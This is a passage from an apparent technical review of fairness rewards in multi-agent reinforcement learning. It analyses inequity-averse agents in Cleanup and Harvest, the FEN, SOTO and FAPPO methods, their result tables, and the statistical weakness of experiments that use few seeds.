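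Practice has changed slowly. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) reviewed papers in which several agents learn from recorded data. Five was the most common number of seeds, and some papers didn't state a number. *RL-IF* (2026) used at least three seeds and reported standard errors. *CIG* (2026) used five, with the interquartile means and bootstrap intervals that Agarwal and colleagues recommended, but these tools don't make five runs more informative about a single game. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on agents built from language models compute their scores from a single run per task, and that published improvements of two or three percentage points may be noise.

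*CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, reports how the 95% interval narrows with more seeds. Averaged over tasks, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Using more than five seeds narrowed it only slightly on most tasks, and with ten it was still between ±5% and ±30%, depending on the task. Five or ten seeds may be enough to distinguish a method that works from one that fails, but they are far too few to detect a 5% welfare loss except on the most predictable tasks.

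Researchers often report gaps this small. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins by which new methods beat old ones in nine papers on self-improving agents, then calculated how many independent runs per method would be needed to detect each margin with 80% power. The median margin, 3.4 percentage points, required between 5 and 23 runs, depending on the benchmark. The lower-quartile margin, 1.2 points, required between 33 and 181.

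## Inequity-averse agents in two social dilemmas

Many experiments with fairness rewards build on work from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) penalised learning agents for getting more or less reward than others in their group. These penalties raised the group's total reward in two games where selfish agents do badly.

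### Cleanup and Harvest

Five agents play each game on a grid, and each sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. It can also fire a fining beam. If the beam hits another agent, the agent that fired it loses 1 and the agent it hit loses 50. A miss has no penalty.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river some distance away. Waste collects in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops once waste covers 40% of the water. Every episode starts at that point, so no agent can eat until one cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples. Economists call this a public-goods problem, because one agent does the work to provide something that all can use.

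Harvest is a commons, a shared resource that its users can exhaust. Apples are more likely to regrow on an empty square when more apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per time step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, none grow back for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents that were forced either to cooperate or to defect. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking where apples were sparse. They then drew Schelling diagrams, which plot what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of others who cooperate. In both games, each agent earned more when all cooperated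 than when all defected, yet an individual could gain by defecting. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), a study of people playing Cleanup, points out that when the other four players cooperate, the fifth earns more by not cleaning.

### The penalties for being behind and ahead

The penalties come from a model of human behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people value an outcome as

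$$U_i=x_i-\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0).$$

The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of person $i$, and the second adds up how far others are behind person $i$. The weight $\alpha$ measures aversion to being behind (disadvantageous inequity), and $\beta$ measures aversion to being ahead (advantageous inequity). Dividing by $n-1$ keeps the penalties comparable in groups of different sizes.

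Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so $\beta\le\alpha$, and that $0\le\beta<1$. In a pair, someone with $\beta=0.5$ who has more is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With $\beta=1$, that person would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. Someone with $\alpha=4$ who has less would pay a dollar to destroy 1.25 dollars of the other person's money.

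Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. In the orchard outcome (12, 6, 3), these weights would give the poorest agent a utility of $3-\tfrac{5}{2}(9+3)=-27$ and the richest $12-\tfrac{0.05}{2}(6+9)\approx 11.6$. An agent therefore loses far more utility from being behind the others than from being ahead of them.

But this formula is for a single payoff, and in Cleanup and Harvest rewards arrive at different moments. An agent that eats an apple now is not really ahead of one that ate an apple a second ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time,

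$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t,$$

where $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s reward at time $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ determines how quickly old rewards fade. At every time step, an agent learns from its own reward minus the two penalties, with $e$ in place of $x$. Each agent can observe everybody's running total.

This makes $\beta=0.05$ a much stronger penalty than it looks, because an agent is penalized for the same apple at every step until the apple has faded from its total. If, for illustration, $\gamma\lambda=0.975$, one apple's contributions to the running total sum to $1/(1-0.975)=40$ over time. An agent that is ahead of everyone then receives a total penalty of $0.05\times40=2$ for eating an apple worth 1 (ignoring the discounting of later penalties). By the same calculation, each agent behind the eater receives a total penalty of $\tfrac{5}{4}\times40=50$.

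### What happened to the total

Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately. Their baseline was agents with the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead collected more in total than the baseline, and two of the five typically did large amounts of cleaning. Aversion to being behind did not raise the total. In Harvest, aversion to being behind helped a great deal, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined others for overharvesting, and the group came to use the apples sustainably. Aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it.

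The paper presents these results as learning curves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives the inequity-averse agents' final collective return as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for its own selfish agents. These figures suggest a threefold gain in Cleanup and a gain of about half in Harvest, but the comparison is rough because they come from two separate sets of training runs.

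The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, both for aversion to being ahead in Cleanup and for aversion to being behind in Harvest. They attribute this to agents' difficulty in connecting an action with a consequence that comes much later. An agent that strips a patch is rewarded immediately, while the loss follows over hundreds of steps. A penalty that arrives while an agent is overharvesting, or a fine from an agent that has just fallen behind, discourages the action at once.

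If this is right, the total rose because the penalties were well-timed training signals, and a signal unrelated to fairness could also raise it. Jaques and colleagues provide some support for this. They rewarded agents for influencing what others did, regardless of anyone's share, and one version reached 1,073 in Harvest while another reached 392 in Cleanup.

### Counting the fines

In Harvest, aversion to being behind increased the number of apples eaten far more than it increased collective return, because fines reduced the return. Each hit takes 50 from the target and 1 from the user, so the group loses 51. In an invented example, selfish agents eat 500 apples without fining anyone, and a group with one punisher eats 900 with six hits per episode. Consumption rises 80%, but collective return rises 19%, to $900-306=594$. With eight hits it would be 492, slightly below the baseline. Hughes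 and colleagues say that the agents cooperate "in a grossly inefficient manner".

The right measure of welfare depends on what a fine represents. If it stands for real damage, such as a robot out of action, it belongs in the total. If it represents a payment, somebody else would normally receive the money, so subtracting all 50 overstates the loss. If it is only a number the designer uses in training, apples eaten are the better measure. In the game, nobody receives the 50 points, so collective return counts them as damage.

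In a simpler test in the same paper, aversion to being behind directly reduced total welfare. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet eaten, though it gained nothing by doing so. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but agents averse to being behind did. In a second version, the richer agent could create extra apples for the poorer one at no loss to itself, and aversion to being ahead led it to do so. The effect on total welfare depended on whether the game let agents reduce inequality by removing apples or by creating them.

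Hughes and colleagues define collective return as the sum of all agents' rewards divided by the length of the episode. They measure equality as 1 minus the Gini index, and sustainability as the average time at which agents collect rewards, which is later if apples last. For Cleanup they also count the waste removed. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues had already used measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). The 2018 paper by Hughes and colleagues plots equality for Cleanup, but for Harvest it plots only return, apples eaten and sustainability. Equality would have been hard to interpret in Harvest because fines can make returns negative.

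The paper is weakest in how it reports uncertainty. Neither the text nor the captions give the number of training runs, a confidence interval or a statistical test. Jaques and colleagues report that they discarded any Harvest run in which an agent never learned to eat apples, and that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. In such runs, total welfare is very high because one fewer agent is depleting the orchard, but the worst-off agent gets nothing. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to study cooperation, but it removes the cases in which total welfare and the worst-off agent's outcome diverge most.

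### Why each aversion suits a different game

An appendix to the paper gives a theoretical explanation. It swaps the two Greek letters, but here $\alpha$ still refers to being behind and $\beta$ to being ahead. In the short run a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns $c$, with $d>c$. If $x$ of $N$ agents cooperate, the average earnings are $\bar R=d-(d-c)\,x/N$.

Cooperators are not ahead of anyone, so aversion to being ahead leaves their payoff at $c$. A defector's payoff falls to

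$$d-\beta(d-\bar R)=d-\beta(d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

A defector loses more when more agents cooperate. If the defector's payoff drops below $c$, cooperating earns more reward even in the short run, and a group with enough cooperators will stay cooperative.

Hughes and colleagues require only that the weight $\beta$ be positive, but this isn't enough. The defector's payoff drops below $c$ only if $\beta x/N>1$, which is impossible unless $\beta$ is greater than 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values, and 0.05 is far below them. The argument can still hold because of the fading totals. An agent with a steady lead is penalized at every step for everything it has recently earned, so the effective weight is $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With $\beta=0.05$, this exceeds 1 once $\gamma\lambda$ is above 0.95. In the earlier illustration it is 2, and cooperating is the better choice when more than half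 the group cooperates. This fits the finding that aversion to being ahead fails unless enough of the group has it.

Aversion to being behind works through fines. A cooperator is behind the average by $(d-c)(1-x/N)$, and the appendix assumes that it loses $\alpha_C$ times this gap, while a defector loses a larger multiple, $\alpha_D$, because punishers mostly hit defectors. Cooperation then pays when

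$$(\alpha_D-\alpha_C)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right)>1.$$

This can hold when there are few cooperators. As cooperators become more common, the gap shrinks and punishers have less reason to fire. Defecting eventually becomes more rewarding again, so the group settles on a mix of cooperators and defectors.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that fines mostly hit defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for it: moving out of a punisher's way may be cooperative in Harvest, and punishers avoid fining other punishers, who might retaliate.

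They attribute the difference between the games to what agents learn first. In Harvest, agents first learn to defect, so there are defectors to punish. In Cleanup, early learning produces several cooperators, enough for aversion to being ahead to have an effect. Cleaning also creates apples for others, which is the quickest way for a leading agent to reduce its penalty, whereas a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the two results were known. One NIPS 2018 reviewer initially thought that the experiments looked "cherry-picked" and wondered why payoffs should be linear in the number of cooperators.

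### Exploitable agents and the choice of baseline

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on the task and that agents averse to being ahead are easy to exploit, since a selfish agent in Cleanup can eat while they clean. The agents react to past rewards and don't predict future ones, which is a problem in games with a lot of chance. The designer also has to decide how many agents get which aversion. That choice is harder when agents have unequal opportunities, which Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) study in *Fairness over Equality*.

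Another reviewer asked why a designer who controls all the agents would not train them to maximise the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues reply that they wanted to know how cooperation can arise among individuals, which a shared reward presupposes, and that shared rewards make it hard for an agent to learn what its own actions contributed. Their experiments therefore show that inequity aversion can improve on selfish learning, but not how much total reward is lost compared with maximising the total directly.

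Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a share of everyone else's. Total welfare rose in both games, but it was divided extremely unequally. In Cleanup, every solution with a collective return above 20 left at least one agent with nothing.

### A repetition with eight training runs

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retested the inequity-averse agent with a newer learning algorithm in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They chose each method's settings using three random seeds, then trained each method on eight new ones. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals. "Benevolent" agents get a bonus that grows with the others' average recent reward, regardless of who is ahead.

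| Game | Agents | Collective return | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 5 agents | Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 5 ± 5 |
| | Inequity-averse | 964 ± 107 | 96 ± 18 |
| | Inequity-averse with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 ± 23 |
| | Benevolent | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 |
| Harvest, 7 agents | Selfish | 211 ± 2 | 28 ± 1 |
| | Inequity-averse | −1,935 ± 4,576 | −771 ± 1,821 |
| | Inequity-averse with look-ahead | 271 ± 66 | 0.3 ± 0.7 |
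| | Benevolent | 657 ± 86 | 0.6 ± 0.7 |

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents collected nearly four times as much in total as selfish agents, and the worst-off agent did much better. They still collected 37% less than the benevolent agents. The gain over selfish agents seems to depend on group size, since with seven agents the totals were 345 ± 296 and 313 ± 193.

The fading totals make an agent that has just cleaned the river look far behind one that has just eaten, even though apples are about to grow for both. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether during tuning, so Mohamed and colleagues used a weak one. The look-ahead agents correct the distorted comparison by adding an estimate of what each agent is about to earn. They also predict the others' rewards instead of observing them. They shared the eating and cleaning almost equally, and their total was only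 12% below that of the benevolent agents, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But when they saw only a 15 × 15 window, as in the 2018 experiments, instead of the whole map, they misjudged who was ahead and cooperation collapsed.

The original result did not reappear in Harvest. The total fell below zero, which is possible only through fines, and Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents were firing at one another. The interval includes the selfish agents' 211, but the inequity-averse agents may still have done worse than that in every run. The interval extends 2.365 times the size of the mean on either side, exactly what eight runs produce if seven end near zero and one near −15,500. The new experiment had seven agents instead of five, a different map and a different learning algorithm, and any of these changes could have turned useful policing into mutual punishment.

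### Combining fairness with altruism

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper with a 2022 conference header that appeared online in July 2026, rewarded agents for both the size and the equality of future returns. With two agents, agent $i$ maximises

$$u_i=\left(a R_i^{\rho}+(1-a)R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

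where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two agents' returns from the current step onwards and $a$ is the weight on its own. (A second term of the same form handles negative returns.) At $\rho=1$ this is a weighted sum, which expresses altruism without any concern for equality. As $\rho$ falls, the smaller return counts for more, as in the alpha-fair family. Other experiments in these games move a welfare function of this kind step by step from the sum towards the minimum.

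The agents had $a=0.3$, so each gave the other's return more weight than its own. In Cleanup, $\rho$ was 0.2. With these values, an agent that gets 8 while its partner gets 2 scores about 3.2, and it scores 5 if both get 5. Wei and colleagues trained every method ten times on a harder version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. In Harvest, they set $\rho$ to 0.6 and trained each method once.

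| Agents | Cleanup: total per step | Cleanup: equality | Harvest: total per step | Harvest: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Trained on the group's total | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

Equality here is 1 when both agents get the same and 0 when one gets everything. Over a 1,000-step episode of Cleanup, agents trained on the combined preference earned about 310 points in total, compared with 180 for agents trained on the total itself. That is a gap of 0.13 points per step, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.02 over ten runs, which is far too large to be luck. The agents trained on the total clearly failed to find the best policy for maximising it. They always split into one cleaner and one eater, whereas with the combined preference both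 agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, which made better use of their limited cleaning capacity.

The results for inequity aversion are much less informative. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents had a slightly higher total than selfish agents, but the difference is meaningless given the reported standard deviation of 0.60. In Harvest, they had the lowest total of the four methods, contrary to what Hughes and colleagues found, but this result is based on one training run per method.

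At least part of the gain from the combined preference came from altruism rather than fairness. When Wei and colleagues varied the two parameters separately in Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning. Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −0.2 mainly made the division of work and apples more equal, and the amount of cleaning stayed about the same. In Harvest, sufficient altruism prevented the agents from depleting the orchard, while changing $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference to their performance. Only an extreme value of −10 improved it somewhat, and the agents still overharvested.

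## Learning efficiency and fairness together: FEN and SOTO

Wei and colleagues found that agents rewarded for a mix of altruism and fairness collected more than agents trained on the total. Jiang and Lu (2019) had already reported a similar result in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), aims for both a high total and equal shares.

### The fair-efficient reward

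FEN tracks each agent's average reward per time step so far, $u_i$. With $\bar u$ as the mean of these averages over all agents, agent $i$ receives

$$\hat r_i=\frac{\bar u/c}{\epsilon+\left|u_i/\bar u-1\right|}.$$

The numerator rises with the group's average, and dividing by $c$, the most an agent can earn in one step, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The denominator grows with the agent's distance from the average, so an agent loses reward by getting ahead as well as by falling behind. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

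The choice of $\epsilon$ also determines how much weight the reward gives to equality. Jiang and Lu set it to 0.1, so an agent exactly at the average receives $10\,\bar u/c$ and one 10% above or below it receives half as much. Closing a 10% gap therefore increases an agent's reward as much as doubling the group's average would, and is usually far easier.

This reward strongly favours equality. In the orchard example, leaving out $c$, the three agents' rewards add up to 48 in outcome A (12, 6, 3), 86 in B (8, 7, 5) and 120 in C (4, 4, 4). C ranks best, as it did on the inequality indices. Each agent would also receive more reward at (1, 1, 1) than at D (6, 2, 1), so the agents can increase their rewards by levelling down.

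Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies under this reward give equal outcomes and lie on the efficient frontier. The proofs concern an endless task with a limited resource that agents can divide in any proportion. If some of the resource is wasted, all agents can take more in proportion to what they have, which raises $\bar u$ and leaves each agent's relative distance from it unchanged. Under these assumptions, equality doesn't lower total welfare. The orchard doesn't satisfy them, because the agents can't split B's 20 apples equally without walking and waiting, which reduces the harvest.

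### The controller, the sub-policies and the gossip step

A single network learned the fair-efficient reward poorly, so FEN gives each agent a controller and four sub-policies. Every 25 or 50 time steps, depending on the game, the controller picks a sub-policy, which then chooses the agent's actions. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward. The first sub-policy learns only from the environment's reward, so it is selfish.

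The other three sub-policies never learn from the environment's reward. Sub-policy $z$ instead receives a reward of $\log p(z\mid o)$, where $p(z\mid o)$ is the probability that the controller picks $z$ when the agent observes $o$, plus a bonus for varied actions. This pushes the three towards different behaviour. After training, controllers mostly picked the selfish sub-policy when their agent was below average and one of the others when it was above. In a ghost-catching game, the other three had each learned to wait in a different corner, away from the ghosts.

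To compute its reward, an agent needs to know $\bar u$. In a large group it can estimate the average by gossip, exchanging numbers only with agents it can see. Each agent starts with its own $u_i$ as its estimate and repeatedly moves towards its neighbours' estimates:

$$\bar u_i\leftarrow\bar u_i+\sum_{j}\frac{\bar u_j-\bar u_i}{\max(d_i,d_j)+1},$$

where the sum runs over agent $i$'s neighbours and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours it has. Suppose three agents with 12, 6 and 3 stand in a row and see only the agent next to them. One round changes their estimates to 10, 7 and 4, the next to 9, 7 and 5, and further rounds bring all three towards the true average of 7.

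### FEN in three games

Jiang and Lu trained every method five times in each of three games. In job scheduling, four agents on a 5 × 5 grid share one server, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the server's square. In the Matthew effect game, named after the saying that the rich get richer, ten agents of unequal size and speed catch ghosts. Each catch earns the agent 1 and makes it bigger and faster, up to a limit.

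The comparison methods were selfish learners, agents that all received the group's average reward (equivalent to training on the total), agents trained on the group's minimum reward, agents trained on the minimum plus 0.01 times the average, and the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues.

| Agents | Server use | Worst-off agent's share of time | Coefficient of variation | Ghosts caught | Worst-off agent's ghosts | Coefficient of variation |
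|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 96% ± 11 | 0 | 1.57 | 791 ± 62 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Trained on the average | 84% ± 7 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 527 ± 113 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Trained on the minimum | 47% ± 8 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 18 ± 8 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Minimum plus average | 63% ± 5 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 441 ± 75 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Inequity-averse | 72% ± 9 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 702 ± 90 | 2 | 0.80 |
| FEN | 90% ± 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 830 ± 22 | 79 | 0.06 |
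| FEN reward, single network | 57% ± 13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 251 ± 12 | 23 | 0.06 |

In job scheduling, the highest possible total is 100% use of the server. The selfish agents came close because one of them usually held the server continuously. Agents trained on the average reward reached only 84%, although their reward did not discourage one agent from doing the same. Jiang and Lu attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward, which Hughes and colleagues had also pointed out.

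FEN's lead of six percentage points over these agents could be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations between the five runs, Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.16. FEN's six-point deficit against the selfish agents is no more certain. The gain for the worst-off agent, from 5% to 18% of the time, is far too large to be due to chance.

Jiang and Lu say that sharing the server inevitably reduces its use because agents have to make way for one another, but the unavoidable loss is tiny. Three handovers can give each agent a quarter of a 1,000-step episode, and even if every handover left the server idle for ten steps, use would be 97%. Most of FEN's loss came from imperfect learning or needlessly frequent switching.

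In the Matthew effect game, FEN caught 57% more ghosts than the agents trained on the average reward, a clear gap. It also caught 5% more than the selfish agents, but that gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5% fewer to 15% more. FEN with gossip did about as well, catching 841 ghosts, 76 of them by the worst-off agent. Replacing FEN's three non-selfish sub-policies with random movement after training left the total about the same but lowered the worst-off agent's catch from 79 to 66.

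Under this game's rules, equality lowers the total catch little and may even raise it. An agent stops growing after 22 to 28 catches, whatever its starting size and speed. With FEN, even the worst-off agent caught 79 ghosts and was fully grown for much of the episode. Among selfish learners, one agent caught 202 but gained no size or speed from the last 170 or so, while the worst-off stayed small and slow. Ten large agents spread over the field can reach ghosts sooner than a few can.

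The inequity-averse agents may have been at a disadvantage. The formula Jiang and Lu print for them compares rewards earned in the same step and omits the fading totals of past rewards that Hughes and colleagues used. If the experiments used this version, an agent in job scheduling loses 5/3 in every step when another agent occupies the server, and nothing when the server is empty.

### A plant where the output is the minimum

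In the third game, five agents collect gems of three types, and each agent makes one kind of part. A product needs one part from every agent, so the number of products equals the output of the least productive agent. Agents trained with FEN made 48 products, compared with 19 for selfish agents, 20 for agents trained on the minimum and 9 for agents trained on the average. The coefficient of variation was 0.10 for FEN and ranged from 0.26 to 0.63 for the other three groups.

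This apparently huge gain in efficiency is over agents trained on the average, which were pursuing a different goal. They earned 1 for each part and 0.01 for each gem, and nothing for a product. Three of the parts need two gems and two need three. With 700 gems in equal numbers of each type, the highest total reward comes from making up to 350 of the two-gem parts and no others, which yields no products. Making equal numbers of all five parts gives at most 58 products, from 290 parts. The efficiency measure here measures the worst-off agent's outcome, and a reward for staying close to the average is a better guide to that outcome than the sum of the agents' rewards.

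FEN made 48 products, 82% of what 700 gems allow. The percentages reported for the other methods fit a total of about 800 gems better, which would put FEN at 72%. Zimmer, Siddique and Weng (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game's published settings differed from those in the code, and used 800 gems in their own runs. They also learned from Jiang and Lu that FEN's selfish sub-policy had to be pre-trained for this game.

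### SOTO: learning to be selfish first

Zimmer and colleagues proposed a method of their own, SOTO (Self-Oriented Team-Oriented networks), which replaces FEN's particular reward with any welfare function $W$ that has a gradient. Let $J_k$ be the expected return of user $k$. A user is whoever experiences the outcome, such as the drivers at a junction that an agent controls. The chain rule says how agent $i$ should change its network's parameters $\theta_i$ to raise welfare:

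$$\nabla_{\theta_i}W(J)=\sum_k\frac{\partial W}{\partial J_k}\,\nabla_{\theta_i}J_k.$$

The first factor is the value of a little more return for user $k$, and the second is the agent's effect on that return. The first factor is $J_k^{-\alpha}$ under alpha-fairness and a fixed weight that depends on the user's rank under the generalized Gini function.

Zimmer and colleagues used $\alpha=0.9$ in one version and Gini weights in the other, with 1/2 for the worst-off agent, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the next and so on. At (12, 6, 3), an extra apple for the poorest agent counts about 3.5 times as much as one for the richest in the first version and 4 times as much in the second. With ten agents, the largest Gini weight is 512 times the smallest. Both versions still rank the orchard outcomes B, A, C, so unlike FEN, neither favors equal but small harvests.

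An agent cannot compute the second factor exactly from what it observes. The agents therefore tell each other their advantages, which are estimates of how much better things went than expected, and each combines these using the welfare weights. This gives an agent confusing feedback, because good or bad news may have nothing to do with its own action. SOTO deals with the problem by giving each agent two networks:

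- The self-oriented network learns only from the agent's own advantages.
- The team-oriented network learns from the combined ones. It sees the actions that the self-oriented network recommends and how well the neighbours are doing, so an agent that is behind can simply copy the selfish recommendation.

At the start of training, the self-oriented network makes every decision. Its share of decisions falls steadily to zero by the halfway point, after which the team-oriented network makes them all. When Zimmer and colleagues trained a single network first on the selfish objective and then on the welfare function, it gradually lost the skills it had learned in the first phase.

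They also prove that the method gets close to the highest welfare under certain conditions, but how close depends on how much one agent's actions affect another's return. They acknowledge that this effect is not negligible when agents cooperate or compete. In the Matthew effect environment, for example, when one agent catches a ghost, the other nine can no longer catch it.

### SOTO's results, and FEN's failure in traffic

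Zimmer and colleagues trained each method five times and computed their statistics from the last 50 episodes of each run. Their ± figures therefore mix variation between episodes with variation between runs. In job scheduling they obtained these averages:

| Agents | Server use | Worst-off agent's share of time | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100% | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| FEN, true average known | 93% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
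| Generalized Gini, single network | 91% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SOTO, generalized Gini | 91% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| SOTO, alpha-fair | 94% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| FEN with gossip | 72% | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| SOTO, generalized Gini, neighbours only | 87% | 0.02 | 1.07 |
| SOTO, alpha-fair, neighbours only | 94% | 0.00 | 1.61 |

The selfish agents had the highest possible total. The fair methods in the upper half of the table lowered use by 6 to 9 percentage points and raised the worst-off agent from 0 to at least 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.25. A single network did as well as SOTO in this easy game.

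When SOTO agents could exchange information only with neighbours during training, most of the fairness disappeared. The alpha-fair version lost 6 points of server use and left the worst-off agent with nothing, so its total was lower than under selfish learning and its minimum was no higher.

In the Matthew effect environment, SOTO with the Gini weights beat FEN on the total, the minimum and the coefficient of variation, while the alpha-fair version beat it on only the total and the minimum. In a variant, only two of the ten agents could collect one of the three types of resource. Under FEN, those two agents collected no more than the others. Under alpha-fair SOTO, they collected many of the restricted resources, which made the outcome less equal but wasted less.

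Two further tests were closer to engineering problems. In the first, nine agents controlled the traffic lights of a 3 × 3 grid of junctions. Selfish agents did no better than lights on a well-chosen fixed cycle. SOTO with the Gini weights had the lowest total waiting time, and FEN had the highest, worse even than lights that changed at random. In the second, 16 computers shared a data-centre network. SOTO kept the total bandwidth high and divided it more equally than FEN, which did worse than even a fixed allocation.

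Zimmer and colleagues traced FEN's failure in traffic to the preference for equality in its reward. FEN performed like the selfish agents for the first 400 episodes, when they let only its selfish sub-policy act, but waiting times rose once the controllers took over. They suggest that several agents probably picked a bad sub-policy at the same moment, which lowered the average. Agents that had done well were then too far above the average, so they picked bad sub-policies too, until the average could fall no further. Zimmer and colleagues saw the same decline in several other games.

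### FAPPO, and mixing fair with efficient behaviour

FEN and SOTO both need special networks. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) tried to do without them in *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FAPPO, applies the generalized Gini function to agents that each train one ordinary network. A second version, AT-FAPPO, adds an attention mechanism that lets agents share information during training.

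Siddique and colleagues tested FAPPO and AT-FAPPO in the Matthew effect and in a small grid world where three agents' moves have random consequences. They compared these methods with FEN, SOTO, ordinary independent learners and three standard methods that train agents on a shared team reward. In the grid world, FAPPO and AT-FAPPO had the highest total reward and the lowest coefficient of variation, and only they raised the minimum reward substantially. FEN and SOTO did badly there, probably because they depend on information about neighbours. FAPPO and AT-FAPPO also did best in the Matthew effect on total reward, minimum reward and equality. Siddique and colleagues present these results as bar charts and don't state the number of training runs.

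It is hard to see how FAPPO's fairness term could produce this result. In FAPPO's formulation, each agent's return depends only on its own policy, so the welfare weight just multiplies that agent's gradient. A poor agent takes larger learning steps than a rich one, but towards the same goal, which FAPPO approximates by the team's reward. If the program follows the formula, the fairness term gives a rich agent no incentive to hold back. The total and the minimum might both rise because agents that have fallen behind learn faster, or because of some unrelated difference in training.

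Silva, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Efficiency vs. Fairness Behavioural Spectrum in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, question the common assumption that efficiency and fairness are opposites. They extended SOTO so that agents combine efficient and equitable recommendations, then tested a range of mixtures in the Matthew effect and traffic control environments. Some mixtures outperformed SOTO, and others outperformed selfish agents with a comparable network. This is weaker evidence than a single mixture outperforming both, especially since they tried a range of mixtures. They conclude that agents can pursue both aims, which they consider especially important when computing the distribution uses up some of the rewards to be distributed.

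### Better learning or free fairness

In the Matthew effect, the agents trained on the average reward were a weak baseline for FEN, because selfish agents, which ignored the group's total, caught 50% more ghosts. The selfish agents could also have been trained much better. Zimmer and colleagues normalised the inputs, estimated advantages with less noise and made a small change to the networks. With these changes, their selfish agents did almost twice as well as those of 2019. If the same gain applies to the Matthew effect, selfish agents would catch about 1,500 ghosts, compared with FEN's original 830. The changes helped the fair methods too, but no fair method dominated the selfish agents in the new runs. Since the selfish agents were much less equal, their total must have been higher than that of FEN or SOTO.

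FEN's single-network version gives a cleaner test of the reward, because it differs from the selfish agents only in the reward it learns from. Switching to the fair-efficient reward lowered server use from 96% to 57%, ghosts caught from 791 to 251 and products from 19 to 15. The worst-off agent did much better in the first two games, going from 0 to 0.10 of the server's time and from 1 ghost to 23. Adding the controller and the separate selfish sub-policy brought the totals back up. That increase is evidence that the agents learned better, but it doesn't show that fairness can be rewarded without lowering total welfare.

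To measure how much fairness lowers total welfare, one would have to give the efficient agents the same help as the fair ones. Jiang and Lu did so in job scheduling. With FEN's hierarchy, agents trained on the average kept the server busy 84% of the time, so the hierarchy alone doesn't explain FEN's 90%. Both figures are well below the 100% that selfish agents later reached. SOTO would allow a closer comparison, because its gradient works equally well with the plain sum as the welfare function, but Zimmer and colleagues ran it with the Gini weights and with $\alpha=0.9$. If the same networks caught 1,600 ghosts when trained on the sum and 1,500 with the Gini weights, the fairness weights would have lowered the total by about 6%, however badly other methods did.

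## Agents with unequal skill or opportunity

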